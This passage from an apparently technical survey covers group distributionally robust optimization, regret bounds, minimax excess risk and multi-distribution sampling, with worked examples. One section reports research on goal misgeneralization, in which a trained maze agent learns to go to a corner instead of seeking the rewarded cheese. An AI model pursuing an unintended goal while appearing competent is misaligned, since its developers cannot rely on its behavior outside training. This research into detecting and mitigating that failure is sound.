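$$L(b_t,\lambda_t)=\sum_e\lambda_{t,e}R_e(b_t),$$

and the weight player tries to make it as large as possible. This is the domain generalization game under interpolation, with a second learner as the adversary. The weights react to the predictor's failures, so the model player needs a regret bound that holds on every sequence.

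Each player has a regret against its own best fixed choice:

$$R_T^{\text{model}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}L(b_t,\lambda_t)-\min_b\sum_{t=1}^{T}L(b,\lambda_t),\qquad R_T^{\text{weight}}=\max_e\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_e(b_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}L(b_t,\lambda_t).$$

Let $\bar b$ be the average of the $b_t$ and $\bar\lambda$ the average of the mixtures. If the risks are convex, then

$$\begin{aligned}\max_eR_e(\bar b)&\le\frac1T\max_e\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_e(b_t)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L(b_t,\lambda_t)+\frac{R_T^{\text{weight}}}{T}\\&=\min_bL(b,\bar\lambda)+\frac{R_T^{\text{model}}+R_T^{\text{weight}}}{T}\\&\le\min_b\max_eR_e(b)+\frac{R_T^{\text{model}}+R_T^{\text{weight}}}{T}.\end{aligned}$$

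The first inequality follows from convexity, as in online-to-batch conversion. The two equalities substitute the definitions of regret, and the last step holds because a mixture's risk is at most that of its riskiest group. So the averaged model's worst-group risk exceeds the lowest possible worst-group risk by at most the sum of the two players' regrets per round. If the risks are not convex, the developer can draw one of the $b_t$ at random for each patient, and the same bound holds for the expected risk in every group.

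In the two-environment example, follow-the-leader has a regret of at most 15 over 1000 rounds, even against mixtures. The weight player can use exponential weights on the two environments, which gives it a regret of at most 37. This is twice the earlier figure of 18.6 because losses here go up to 2. The two regrets add up to at most 52, or 0.052 per round. The averaged $b$ therefore has a worst-group risk of at most $0.5+0.052$, within about 0.05 of the risk of the best choice, $b=0$.

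Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, proved a result of this kind for games with finitely many moves. One player uses exponential weights, and the other sees that player's move and makes the best reply. A player who always makes the best reply has no positive regret, so only the first player's regret remains in the bound. They also gave a short proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem, which states that in such games it makes no difference which player must reveal its strategy first.

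### Three updates by hand

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned the game into a training algorithm for group DRO. Each update has three steps:

1. Draw a group at random, with equal chances, and then a training case from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the current model's loss on the case, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
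3. Take a gradient step on the case, with a step size proportional to the group's new weight.

Suppose training starts from $b=0.8$, the best choice for average risk when 90% of the data come from A. The two weights start equal, and both $\eta$ and the base step size are 0.5. If the algorithm draws B first, the loss is 1.62. B's weight grows by a factor of $e^{0.81}$, or 2.25, and is 0.69 after rescaling. The slope of B's loss at 0.8 is 1.8, so $b$ falls by $0.5\times0.69\times1.8$, or 0.62.

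| Update | Group drawn | Loss | New weight of B | New $b$ | Worst-group risk of new $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| 1 | B | 1.62 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 2 | A | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 3 | B | 0.87 | 0.75 | −0.17 | 0.69 |

The parameter overshoots in both directions, but the three new values average 0.11, which has a lower worst-group risk (0.61) than any of the three.

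For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues bound the averaged model's expected shortfall by a quantity proportional to $m/\sqrt T$, where $m$ is the number of groups and $T$ is the number of updates. With their constants, the bound for this example is 1.04 after 1000 updates and 0.10 after 100,000. In *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, Manoj and Patel (2026) regard this slow rate as a general weakness of regret-based training, because ten times the accuracy takes 100 times as many rounds. Their method for linear regression needs only about 4.6 times as many steps for the same improvement, up to logarithmic factors. However, each step solves a system of linear equations, and the method does not extend to neural networks.

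### Collecting data where it is needed

The developer may also have to decide how many cases to collect from each group. One approach is to collect enough from every group to learn it separately. With $k$ groups, a finite class $\mathcal{H}$ of predictors and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, this takes on the order of $k\ln|\mathcal{H}|/\varepsilon^2$ cases. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, use the two-player game to reduce this to the order of

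$$\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}|+k\ln(k/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure.

The saving is possible because the two players need different data. The model player compares all the predictors on the current mixture, and a single case drawn from that mixture gives an unbiased estimate of every predictor's risk. The weight player compares all the groups under the current predictor, which takes one case from each group. Those $k$ cases do not depend on either player's choices, so the weight player can reuse them for $k$ rounds. Each round therefore uses two new cases on average, however many groups there are.

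An earlier section counted $2^{3200}$ linear rules with 100 weights of 32 bits each. For that class, with ten hospitals and $\delta=0.05$, the numerator is about 2270, compared with 22,180 for learning each hospital separately. Apart from constants, learning all ten hospitals together takes little more data than learning one.

For infinite classes of VC dimension $d$, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, reduced the number of cases needed to order $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm returns a randomized predictor, which draws a rule from the class for each patient. They also prove that a learner that must return a single rule from the class can need on the order of $dk/\varepsilon^2$ cases, which cancels the saving. A majority vote over the rules avoids the randomness, but Haghtalab,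 Jordan and Zhao prove only that its worst-group error is at most about twice the best rule's.

These methods also require the developer to return to the hospitals for more data during training. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) studies how many rounds of collection this takes. Suppose some rule is perfect at all of 100 hospitals. One hospital needs $d$ cases to learn, ten need $d/10$ each and the other 89 need $d/100$ each, but the developer does not know which is which. With three rounds, the developer can take $d/100$ cases from every hospital, then $d/10$ from each of the 11 still unsolved, and finally $d$ from the last one, for a total of $3.1d$. With two rounds, the developer has to skip a stage and needs at least about $10d$. With one round, the total is $100d$.

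When no rule is perfect, about $\sqrt k$ rounds are enough to learn from the optimal number of cases, up to logarithmic factors. Zhang and colleagues' method takes on the order of $\ln(k)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, which is about 1800 for 100 hospitals and $\varepsilon=0.05$. A hospital network could handle a few dozen requests for records with difficulty, but not 1800.

### Why group DRO needed strong regularization

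Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks in which an irrelevant attribute usually accompanies the label. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The CelebA task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and few of the blond people are men. The MultiNLI task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction. Each combination of label and attribute is a group. The smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4795 training images.

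The table gives accuracy on the worst group of the test set, in percent.

| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Standard | Group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | ERM | 21.3 | 37.8 | |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | Group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | |
| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
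| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With standard training, group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. The networks were large enough to classify at least 99% of the training cases correctly in every group, so no group had a high loss for the weight player to emphasize. The idea behind the game's inequality still applies, but it concerns risk on the data used in the game, and the networks failed on new members of the small groups. Strong regularization stops the network from fitting every training case. Under the strong penalty, ERM fits the small groups poorly, with a worst-group training accuracy of 35.7% on Waterbirds, while group DRO keeps it at 97.5%. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy on Waterbirds was only slightly lower than ERM's, at 93.2% compared with 93.8%.

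A simpler remedy is to sample every group equally often and keep the weights fixed. For convex losses, the worst-group solution also minimizes the weighted risk for some fixed set of weights. These weights are equal in the two-environment example, but in general a developer may not know them in advance. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. After a search over training settings, equal sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, 83.3% on CelebA and 64.8% on MultiNLI, compared with 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% for group DRO.

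These results depended on good information about the groups. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues chose the settings using a validation set in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and water. They expect tuning to be harder without such a set. When they replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, making 64 groups, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, still about twice ERM's 37.8%.

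Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao later questioned whether strong regularization is necessary. Their version draws training cases from the groups in proportion to the weights, whereas group DRO draws from the groups equally and scales the gradients by the weights. With standard training, their version reached 88.9% accuracy on the worst group in CelebA, compared with 41.7% for group DRO in their replication. It also did better in nearly every other setting, but with early stopping on MultiNLI it reached only 43.1%, compared with 77.7% for group DRO. Both methods try to minimize the same worst-group training loss, so the differences must come from the path training takes. The regret argument does not cover this because it requires a convex loss, and a neural network's loss is not convex.

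### Known groups and new domains

All these tests use the same groups in training and testing, so they show what happens when the proportions change. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested algorithms on domains absent from training. They built the DomainBed suite, with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing settings, because earlier papers' results were hard to compare when their experimental conditions differed so much. Carefully implemented ERM achieved state-of-the-art performance across all seven datasets.

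This is consistent with the Waterbirds results, because ERM can be hard to beat on average and still fail on a small group. A method that protects the known groups may also not help with a new one, as happened with group DRO on the camera-trap photographs.

More recent work tries to relax the assumption that test data are mixtures of known groups. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that the training data may represent each group poorly, especially if the group changes over time. Their algorithm first alters each training case in the direction that raises its loss, with a penalty for moving it far. It then updates the group weights and the model much as group DRO does.

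Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, assume that the developer also has unlabeled data from the new domain, as a hospital might if it had X-rays but no confirmed diagnoses. Their method uses the inputs from the new domain and considers only mixtures of the known relationships between inputs and labels. In a simulation with two sources, they varied the first source's share of the training data from 10% to 90%. ERM's worst-case risk changed with the share, while group DRO's stayed stable and the new method's was lower than both. The comparison favors the new method because it minimizes the quantity being scored, but it still illustrates why ERM is risky when the training proportions are arbitrary.

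### Low regret on every group

Group DRO assumes that a new case's group is unknown at test time, so it produces one predictor for all groups. As *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) points out, this assumption rules out a separate classifier for each group. If the learner can see which groups a case belongs to, it can aim for low regret on each group's rounds, which is easy when the groups do not overlap.

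Overlapping groups make this harder. Each combination of memberships could in principle have its own learner, but 20 groups allow about a million combinations, most with hardly any patients. Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, instead copy every predictor once for each group. A copy is awake when the patient belongs to its group and asleep otherwise, and the learner chooses among the awake copies.

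A simple algorithm shows why this works. Give each of the $N$ copies a weight $v_i$, starting at 1, and a learning rate $\eta_i\le1/2$. In each round, follow an awake copy with probability proportional to $\eta_iv_i$. Let $r_{t,i}$ be the learner's expected loss minus the loss of copy $i$, with losses between 0 and 1. Multiply the weight of each awake copy by $1+\eta_ir_{t,i}$ and leave the others alone. The average of $r_{t,i}$ under the learner's own probabilities is zero, so the gains and losses in weight cancel and the total stays at $N$. No single weight can therefore exceed $N$. Since $\ln(1+x)\ge x-x^2$ for $x\ge-1/2$, a copy that is awake in $T(g)$ rounds satisfies

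$$\sum_{t:\,x_t\in g}r_{t,i}\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta_i}+\eta_iT(g).$$

With $\eta_i=\sqrt{\ln N/T(g)}$, the right side is $2\sqrt{T(g)\ln N}$, so the learner has low regret on every group at once. Including copies that are always awake also bounds its regret on the whole population.

The guarantee is weak for small groups. With ten models and 20 groups, $N=210$, and the bound is about 0.05 per patient for a group of 10,000 and 0.15 for a group of 1000. For a group of ten, the formula gives a total of 14.6, which is more than the group could lose. The bound depends on the group's own size, so patients outside the group do not make it worse, but they do not make it much better either.

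Missing feedback weakens the guarantee further. Blum and Lykouris consider settings where the learner sees the outcome only after a positive decision, as when a bank learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. The learner must sometimes approve a case just to learn from it. One of their algorithms has regret of order $T^{1/6}\sqrt{T(g)\ln N}$. For a million rounds, this is ten times the order of the bound with full feedback. Their other two algorithms avoid the factor of $T^{1/6}$, but their bounds grow faster with the size of the group and also with the number of groups.

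Whether a learner can do nearly as well on each group as that group's best rule also depends on the choice of score. Suppose two groups share 100 patients who look identical, half of them sick. The first group also has 950 healthy patients and the second 950 sick ones, all easy to recognize. If each group's score is the average of its false-positive and false-negative rates, the first group's score is 2.5% when the learner calls the shared patients sick and 50% when it calls them healthy. The scores are reversed for the second group. Whatever the learner does, one group's score is at least 26%, far above the 2.5% that group's best rule achieves. This conflict disappears if the score is a plain count of errors, because a mistake on a shared patient then counts the same in both groups.

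## Should each distribution be judged against its own best predictor?

Group DRO gives the most weight to the group with the highest risk. That makes sense if a high risk means that the predictor is doing badly there, but some groups are simply harder to predict, as the American intensive care records were for the sepsis models. An alternative is to subtract from each risk the lowest risk attainable on the same distribution, which leaves the excess risk:

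$$R_P(b)-\min_{b'\in\mathcal B}R_P(b').$$

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose the predictor whose largest excess risk over a set $\mathcal P$ of possible test distributions is as small as possible:

$$\min_{b\in\mathcal B}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P}\left[R_P(b)-\min_{b'\in\mathcal B}R_P(b')\right].$$

In the name "minimax regret optimization", "regret" means excess risk, which is a common usage. The objective is Savage's rule from 1951, with test distributions as the states of the world, and the developer still chooses one predictor before deployment. *Robust Learning in Heterogeneous Contexts* (2021) had already used worst-case excess risk, because the lowest achievable risk can differ between contexts. Subtracting those lowest risks matters when an adversary picks the weights on the contexts, since with fixed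 weights it only changes the objective by a constant.

### One benchmark for the run, or one for each round

Regret compares a whole run with a single fixed predictor, whereas excess risk compares each round with the best predictor for that round alone. Suppose each round is a test distribution with risk $f_t$. The learner's total excess risk is then at least its regret, because

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_b f_t(b)\ \le\ \min_b\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(b).$$

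The left side lets the benchmark change every round, the extreme case of a comparator that changes over time. The right side minus the left side equals total excess risk minus regret, and this difference does not depend on the learner. When A and B alternate for 1000 rounds, the left side is 0 and the right side is 500. On this run, follow-the-leader has a regret of about 4.7 and a total excess risk of about 504.7.

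With one round, the two measures are the same. Over $T$ rounds, a predictor with excess risk at most $r$ on every distribution in the set has regret at most $rT$ on any sequence drawn from the set. This bound is weak because it grows in proportion to $T$, but $b=0$ reaches it in the two-environment example if every round is A.

Low regret guarantees even less about excess risk in a particular round. Follow-the-leader still has an excess risk of 2 when B comes after a long run of A.

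The same inequality shows that including mixtures of environments does not change Agarwal and Zhang's objective, just as it does not change worst-group risk. The lowest risk on a mixture is at least the weighted average of the lowest risks on its parts, so a predictor's excess risk on the mixture is at most the weighted average of its excess risks on the parts, and so at most the largest of them.

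### When one environment is noisier

Suppose that outcomes in B now vary around $-1$ with variance 2. With half the squared error as the loss, this adds 1 to the risk of every predictor in B:

$$R_A(b)=\frac{(b-1)^2}{2},\qquad R_B(b)=\frac{(b+1)^2}{2}+1.$$

The best predictor for B is still $b=-1$, and the developer cannot remove the extra 1. But the extra 1 changes the worst-group choice, because that choice makes the two risks equal.

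| Objective | $b$ | Risk in A | Risk in B | Excess risk in A | Excess risk in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group risk | −0.5 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| Largest excess risk | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the extra loss were 2 or more, the worst-group choice would be $b=-1$, and the easy-to-predict environment would have no influence. Minimizing the largest excess risk gives $b=0$ regardless of the noise.

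Regret over a sequence has the same immunity to noise, because the learner and the comparator both suffer the extra 1.

Agarwal and Zhang give a similar example with squared error and only two candidate predictions, 0.3 and 0.6. The outcome is always 0.1 under one distribution. Under the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so every prediction has a risk of at least 0.25.

| Prediction | Risk, constant outcome | Risk, random outcome | Largest risk | Largest excess risk |
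|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Worst-group risk selects 0.6, which lowers the risk on the random outcome by 0.03 but raises it on the constant one by 0.21. This result does not depend on the odd choice of candidates. If any number is allowed, worst-group risk selects 0.5, which has an excess risk of 0.16 on the constant outcome, while the other objective selects 0.3, which has an excess risk of 0.04 on each outcome.

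The benchmark has to be the best predictor for the distribution, not the best prediction for the outcome that occurred. Bitar (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization*, calls regret against the first ex ante and regret against the second ex post. Someone who knew the outcome in advance would have zero loss, so the ex post regret of predicting 0.3 for the random outcome is the prediction's full risk of 0.29, including the noise.

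Bitar studies the ex post measure for decisions with linear costs. In this setting, guarding against every distribution within a set distance of the expected one is equivalent to adding a penalty that grows with the distance between the chosen decision and the farthest allowed one. Greater uncertainty therefore moves the choice toward the middle of the allowed set.

### When the benchmark misleads

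Agarwal and Zhang also give a case in which choosing a predictor by worst-group risk is arguably better. It has two distributions and three predictors, with the following risks.

| Predictor | Risk on $P_1$ | Risk on $P_2$ | Largest risk | Largest excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| $f_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| $f_3$ | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimizing the largest excess risk selects $f_2$. Its risk is 0.01 lower than that of $f_3$ on $P_1$ but 0.5 higher on $P_2$, a trade that few developers would want.

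The cause is $f_1$, whose risk on $P_1$ is too low for any predictor that also works on $P_2$ to match. Without $f_1$, the largest excess risk would be 0.5 for $f_2$ and 0.01 for $f_3$, and the objective would select $f_3$. This is Chernoff's objection to Savage's rule, that an option nobody would pick can reverse the choice between two others. It could happen in practice if, as Agarwal and Zhang suggest, the best predictor for some distribution owes its low risk to overfitting.

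Whether to subtract the benchmark also depends on what the developer cares about. In the noisy version of the two-environment example, patients in B have a risk of 1.5 under $b=0$ and 1.125 under $b=-0.5$. A developer who wants to limit the harm to the worst-off patients, whatever its source, should prefer $b=-0.5$. Excess risk is the better measure for a developer who doesn't want to make predictions much worse for A to improve them slightly for B.

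### How much data and computation it takes

In Agarwal and Zhang's analysis, the learner has $n$ cases from one training distribution. Each test distribution on the learner's list reweights that distribution, making no kind of case more than $B$ times as common. The learner estimates each risk by the reweighted average loss on its cases, then minimizes the largest estimated excess risk.

For a bounded loss with limited slope, its largest excess risk is, with high probability, above the lowest possible value by at most the order of $B/\sqrt n$. (This leaves out factors for the complexity of the class and the length of the list.) With squared error and a convex class, the amount is at most of order

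$$\sqrt{\frac{r^*B}{n}}+\frac Bn,$$

where $r^*$ is that lowest possible value. If one predictor is best on every distribution, $r^*$ is zero and only $B/n$ remains. For $B=2$ and 10,000 cases, $B/\sqrt n$ is 0.02 and $B/n$ is 0.0002. But if $r^*$ is 0.04, the square-root term is 0.0028, so the fastest rate requires a predictor that is nearly best everywhere.

Minimizing worst-group risk cannot always achieve this rate, even for worst-group risk itself. Agarwal and Zhang construct a case with two distributions and $B=2$ in which this method's worst-group risk exceeds the minimum by at least the order of $\sqrt{(\ln n)/n}$. A sample gives a noisy estimate of any single risk, but much of that noise cancels when we subtract the risks of two similar predictors, because they make similar errors on the same cases.

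The largest $B$ on the list determines the guarantee for every distribution, including those close to the training data. Agarwal and Zhang's scaled version divides each excess risk by a quantity that grows with that distribution's own $B$. If a single predictor is best on every distribution, this scaling gives each one a guarantee that depends only on its own reweighting.

The training algorithm is the two-player game used for worst-group risk, except that the weights respond to excess risk. At $b=0$ in the noisy example, the risks are 0.5 and 1.5 but the excess risks are equal, so ordinary group DRO would keep raising B's weight, while the new version would leave the weights unchanged.

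*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) points out that the objective has a kink wherever two groups tie for worst, which remains a difficulty. In this example, the kink is exactly at the solution.

The algorithm also needs the lowest risk on each distribution, which the developer has to estimate. An error in the estimate acts like leftover noise. If the developer estimated the lowest risk in B as 0.4 when it was actually 1, the algorithm would choose $b=-0.3$, which has an excess risk of 0.845 in A.

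In *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) estimate the minimum risk on each distribution with a separate run of stochastic optimization. Errors in these estimates bias the gradients used to train the main predictor, but the researchers prove a bound on this bias.

### Shifts that move the data

Reweighting the training data cannot represent kinds of cases that never occur in it. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, October 2026) analyzes excess risk under shifts that move cases to new values, as a miscalibrated instrument would. The learner sees a source distribution, and an adversary chooses a target distribution within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of it. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square amount that cases must move, counting both measurements and outcomes, to turn one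 distribution into the other.

How much harm a small shift can do depends on the regression problem. Take one measurement $x$ and an outcome $y=ax+e$, where the noise $e$ is uncorrelated with $x$. Let $v$ be the average of $x^2$ and $\sigma^2$ the average of $e^2$. The best slope is the average of $xy$ divided by the average of $x^2$. If the adversary moves each $x$ by $\delta$ and each $y$ by $\eta$, the best slope changes by approximately

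$$\frac{\mathbb E[\delta(e-ax)+\eta x]}{v},$$

which is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sigma^2+a^2v+v}\,/\,v$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Under squared error, being wrong about the slope by $s$ gives an excess risk of $s^2v$. The largest excess risk is therefore about

$$\kappa\varepsilon^2,\qquad \kappa=1+a^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{v}.$$

The adversary can move the slope equally far in either direction, so for small $\varepsilon$ the learner can do no better than choose the midpoint. Nietert and Kuhn call $\kappa$ the condition number and derive it for any number of measurements and outcomes. With $a=\sigma^2=v=1$, $\kappa$ is 3, and a shift of size 0.1 can force an excess risk of about 0.03. Noisier outcomes or less variable measurements make $\kappa$ larger.

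As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, ERM and all the robust methods they study reach this rate up to a constant factor. The methods differ when $\varepsilon$ is fixed. The table gives, up to constant factors, each method's largest excess risk over all problems with $p$ measurements, $m$ outcomes and condition number at most $\kappa$, where $\kappa\ge2$.

| Method | What it minimizes | Largest excess risk |
|---|---|---|
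| ERM | Risk on the source | Unbounded |
| Distributionally robust optimization | Largest risk within distance $\varepsilon$ | $\bigl(\sqrt{\min(p,m)}\,\kappa+\sqrt{m\kappa}\bigr)\varepsilon^2$ |
| Minimax regret optimization | Largest excess risk within distance $\varepsilon$ | $\kappa\varepsilon^2$ |
| Spectral-norm regularization | Source risk plus a penalty on large coefficients | $\kappa\varepsilon^2$ |

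No method can improve on the order of $\kappa\varepsilon^2$. ERM fails when a measurement shrinks almost to zero in the source. Suppose that in the target $x$ is $0.5$ or $-0.5$ with equal probability and $y$ is always 0. With $\varepsilon=1$, the adversary can shrink $x$ to $\pm0.001$ in the source and move $y$ to $\pm0.5$, with the same sign as $x$. ERM then fits a slope of 500 and has an excess risk of 62,500 on the target. Shrinking $x$ further would increase this risk. Spectral-norm regularization, which here adds the squared slope to the risk, chooses a slope of about 0.0005.

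Distributionally robust optimization fails because of another form of the noise problem. In Nietert and Kuhn's constructions, independent noise in many outcomes adds a constant to the target risk. That constant cancels from excess risk, but it makes the method put too large a coefficient on a measurement that the adversary has shrunk. The failure requires noise spread over many outcomes, and the method achieves the optimal rate when there is only one, such as a single patient's blood pressure.

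In simulations with $p=m$, the excess risk of distributionally robust optimization grew roughly as the square root of the dimension, while that of the two optimal methods did not. For 200 measurements and 200 outcomes, Nietert and Kuhn's formulas give excess risks of about 7.6 for ERM and 0.003 for spectral-norm regularization. These simulations used a shift designed to separate the methods. In a test on Czech network traffic, where the researchers halved one channel of the data, the methods ranked similarly but the gap was smaller.

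In the simulations, the best method depended on how far the developer's estimate of the shift was from its true size. Spectral-norm regularization did best when the developer underestimated the shift, and minimax regret optimization did best for most overestimates. With very large overestimates, ERM beat both. A simple penalty on the coefficients reaches the optimal rate without any estimate of the lowest risk on each possible target, which may be the most useful result for a developer.

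### Patients with different tests

In hospitals, risks are often unequal for the more ordinary reason that patients have had different tests. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, November 2026) treats patients with the same combination of tests as a group. If two groups come from the same population and one has had extra tests, that group's lowest attainable loss is no higher than the other's, provided its predictors can ignore the extra tests. Worst-group training may therefore concentrate on patients whose tests provide little information about the outcome.

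Their method minimizes the largest excess loss across groups. Each group has its own network for processing its tests, and all groups share the final layer. An extra term in the objective encourages the networks to represent patients with the same outcome in similar ways. To estimate a group's lowest loss, the developers train models on part of its data, measure the models' loss on the rest, and subtract a margin for uncertainty.

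The advantage is clearest in simulated data, where each group's lowest possible loss can be calculated. In one simulation, the largest group had 4000 patients and tests so noisy that its lowest possible loss was 1.01, close to the 1.10 of a constant prediction. The smallest group had 100 patients and a lowest possible loss of 0.15. Group DRO gave most weight to the largest group, whose loss it could hardly reduce, and left the smallest with an excess loss of 0.51. Switching to excess loss, with everything else the same, reduced this to 0.39. When the smallest group had 30 patients and the largest 20,000, the two objectives gave similar results, because the smallest group then had both the highest loss and the highest excess loss.

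The benefit was less consistent on medical data. On mammography data, Konti and colleagues report up to 95% less excess loss than earlier methods, but their comparisons suggest that most of this gain comes simply from protecting the worst group. With the original mammography groups and without the additional term, the largest excess loss was 2.587 for ERM, 0.177 for group DRO and 0.165 for the excess-loss version.

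On heart disease data from four hospitals, the excess-loss version scored 0.276, worse than group DRO's 0.197. One hospital had only 123 patients, and the margin for uncertainty lowered its estimated minimum from 0.238 to 0.076. That made the hospital appear to have far more room for improvement than the data supported. Subtracting a benchmark seems worthwhile only when the benchmarks differ substantially and there is enough data for the developer to estimate them.

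### Training an agent on the levels where it falls shortest

The same objective appears in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses it to counter goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In one environment, a mouse is rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so a mouse that has learned to go to the corner does almost as well as one that has learned to find cheese.

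Each maze layout is a level, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, with later rewards discounted. The counterpart of excess risk is the policy's shortfall,

$$\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call it expected regret. Their first theorem concerns the usual training objective, the average reward over a fixed distribution of levels. If the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training levels, always going to the corner lowers the average reward by at most 0.01. A training method that stops within 0.01 of the maximum may therefore produce a policy that always goes to the corner, which can fail badly if the cheese is usually elsewhere after deployment.

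Their other theorem concerns policies that nearly minimize the largest shortfall. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so that minimum is zero. A policy within 0.01 of the minimum falls short by at most 0.01 in every level, and therefore also on average over any distribution of levels, including distributions in which the cheese is never in the corner.

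The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a shortfall of 0.01 in every level is much harder to achieve than an average of 0.01 over the training levels. The guarantee is also weaker if the agent cannot see which level it is in. In the two-environment example, a learner that must choose $b$ without knowing the environment cannot get its largest excess risk below 0.5. Minimizing that largest excess risk gives $b=0$, which still has an excess risk of 0.5 if every deployment turns out to be A.

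Maximizing the lowest reward over levels would not solve the problem either. In an unsolvable maze, every policy gets zero reward, so the lowest reward is zero whatever the agent does elsewhere. The shortfall there is also zero, so an adversary that seeks large shortfalls gains nothing by choosing that maze.

### Where the maze experiments succeeded and failed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three kinds of maze. In the second kind, the cheese usually lay on a dish during training, but they were apart in the tests. In the third, the agent collected keys to open chests. Most training levels had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was useful, but the test levels had far more keys than chests. They varied the share of informative training levels from 0.001% to 10%. In an informative level, the intended and unintended goals call for different behavior.

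The standard method, domain randomization, samples levels from a fixed distribution. It needed about 10% of levels to be informative to learn the intended goal in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze.

The rival methods store levels on which the agent's estimated shortfall is large and repeatedly train the agent on them. In the corner maze, all of them succeeded when 1% of levels were informative, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL, the most successful, also makes random edits to stored levels. When it had the true maximum reward for each level, it learned the intended goal in all three environments at every nonzero share of informative levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

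If none of the original levels are informative, the adversary can find informative levels only if its edits can create them. The edits in the main experiments could not do this. In a further experiment, where edits could move the cheese out of the corner, ACCEL prevented the failure even when the original levels included no informative ones.

The true maximum is rarely available outside a simple maze, so a more practical version uses the highest reward the agent has obtained in the level. In the key mazes, this estimate was too low for the informative levels, because they had few chests and the agent seldom obtained a high reward there by chance. The shortfall therefore looked small, the adversary neglected those levels, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. A bad estimate of the benchmark also misdirected training in the case of the small hospital in the heart data.

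Both the theorem and the experiments assume that developers can train the agent in the rare levels and that the reward there is correct, though developers don't have to know in advance what the unintended goal is or which levels reveal it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. If the reward in those levels mistakenly favored the corner, an agent that went to the cheese would have the larger shortfall, and the adversary would train it to ignore the cheese.

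## What does regret miss when the best predictor changes?

Suppose the two-environment example runs for 500 rounds of A and then 500 rounds of B, as if a laboratory had replaced its instrument halfway through. Follow-the-leader loses about 501 and the best fixed predictor, $b=0$, loses 500, so the regret is about 1.25. Almost all of the loss was avoidable, because a learner that copies the best choice for the previous round loses 0.5 in round 1 and 2 in round 501, a total of 2.5.

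Follow-the-leader adapts slowly because it gives every past round equal weight. After 100 rounds of B it still predicts 0.67, and its prediction reaches zero only at the end of the run. Its regret stays low because no fixed predictor does well in both halves.

If A and B alternate, the copying learner is wrong in every round after the first and loses 1998.5, compared with 500 for $b=0$ and about 505 for follow-the-leader. Measuring regret against the best fixed predictor therefore favors learners that ignore brief changes, but it doesn't show when a learner fails to follow lasting ones.

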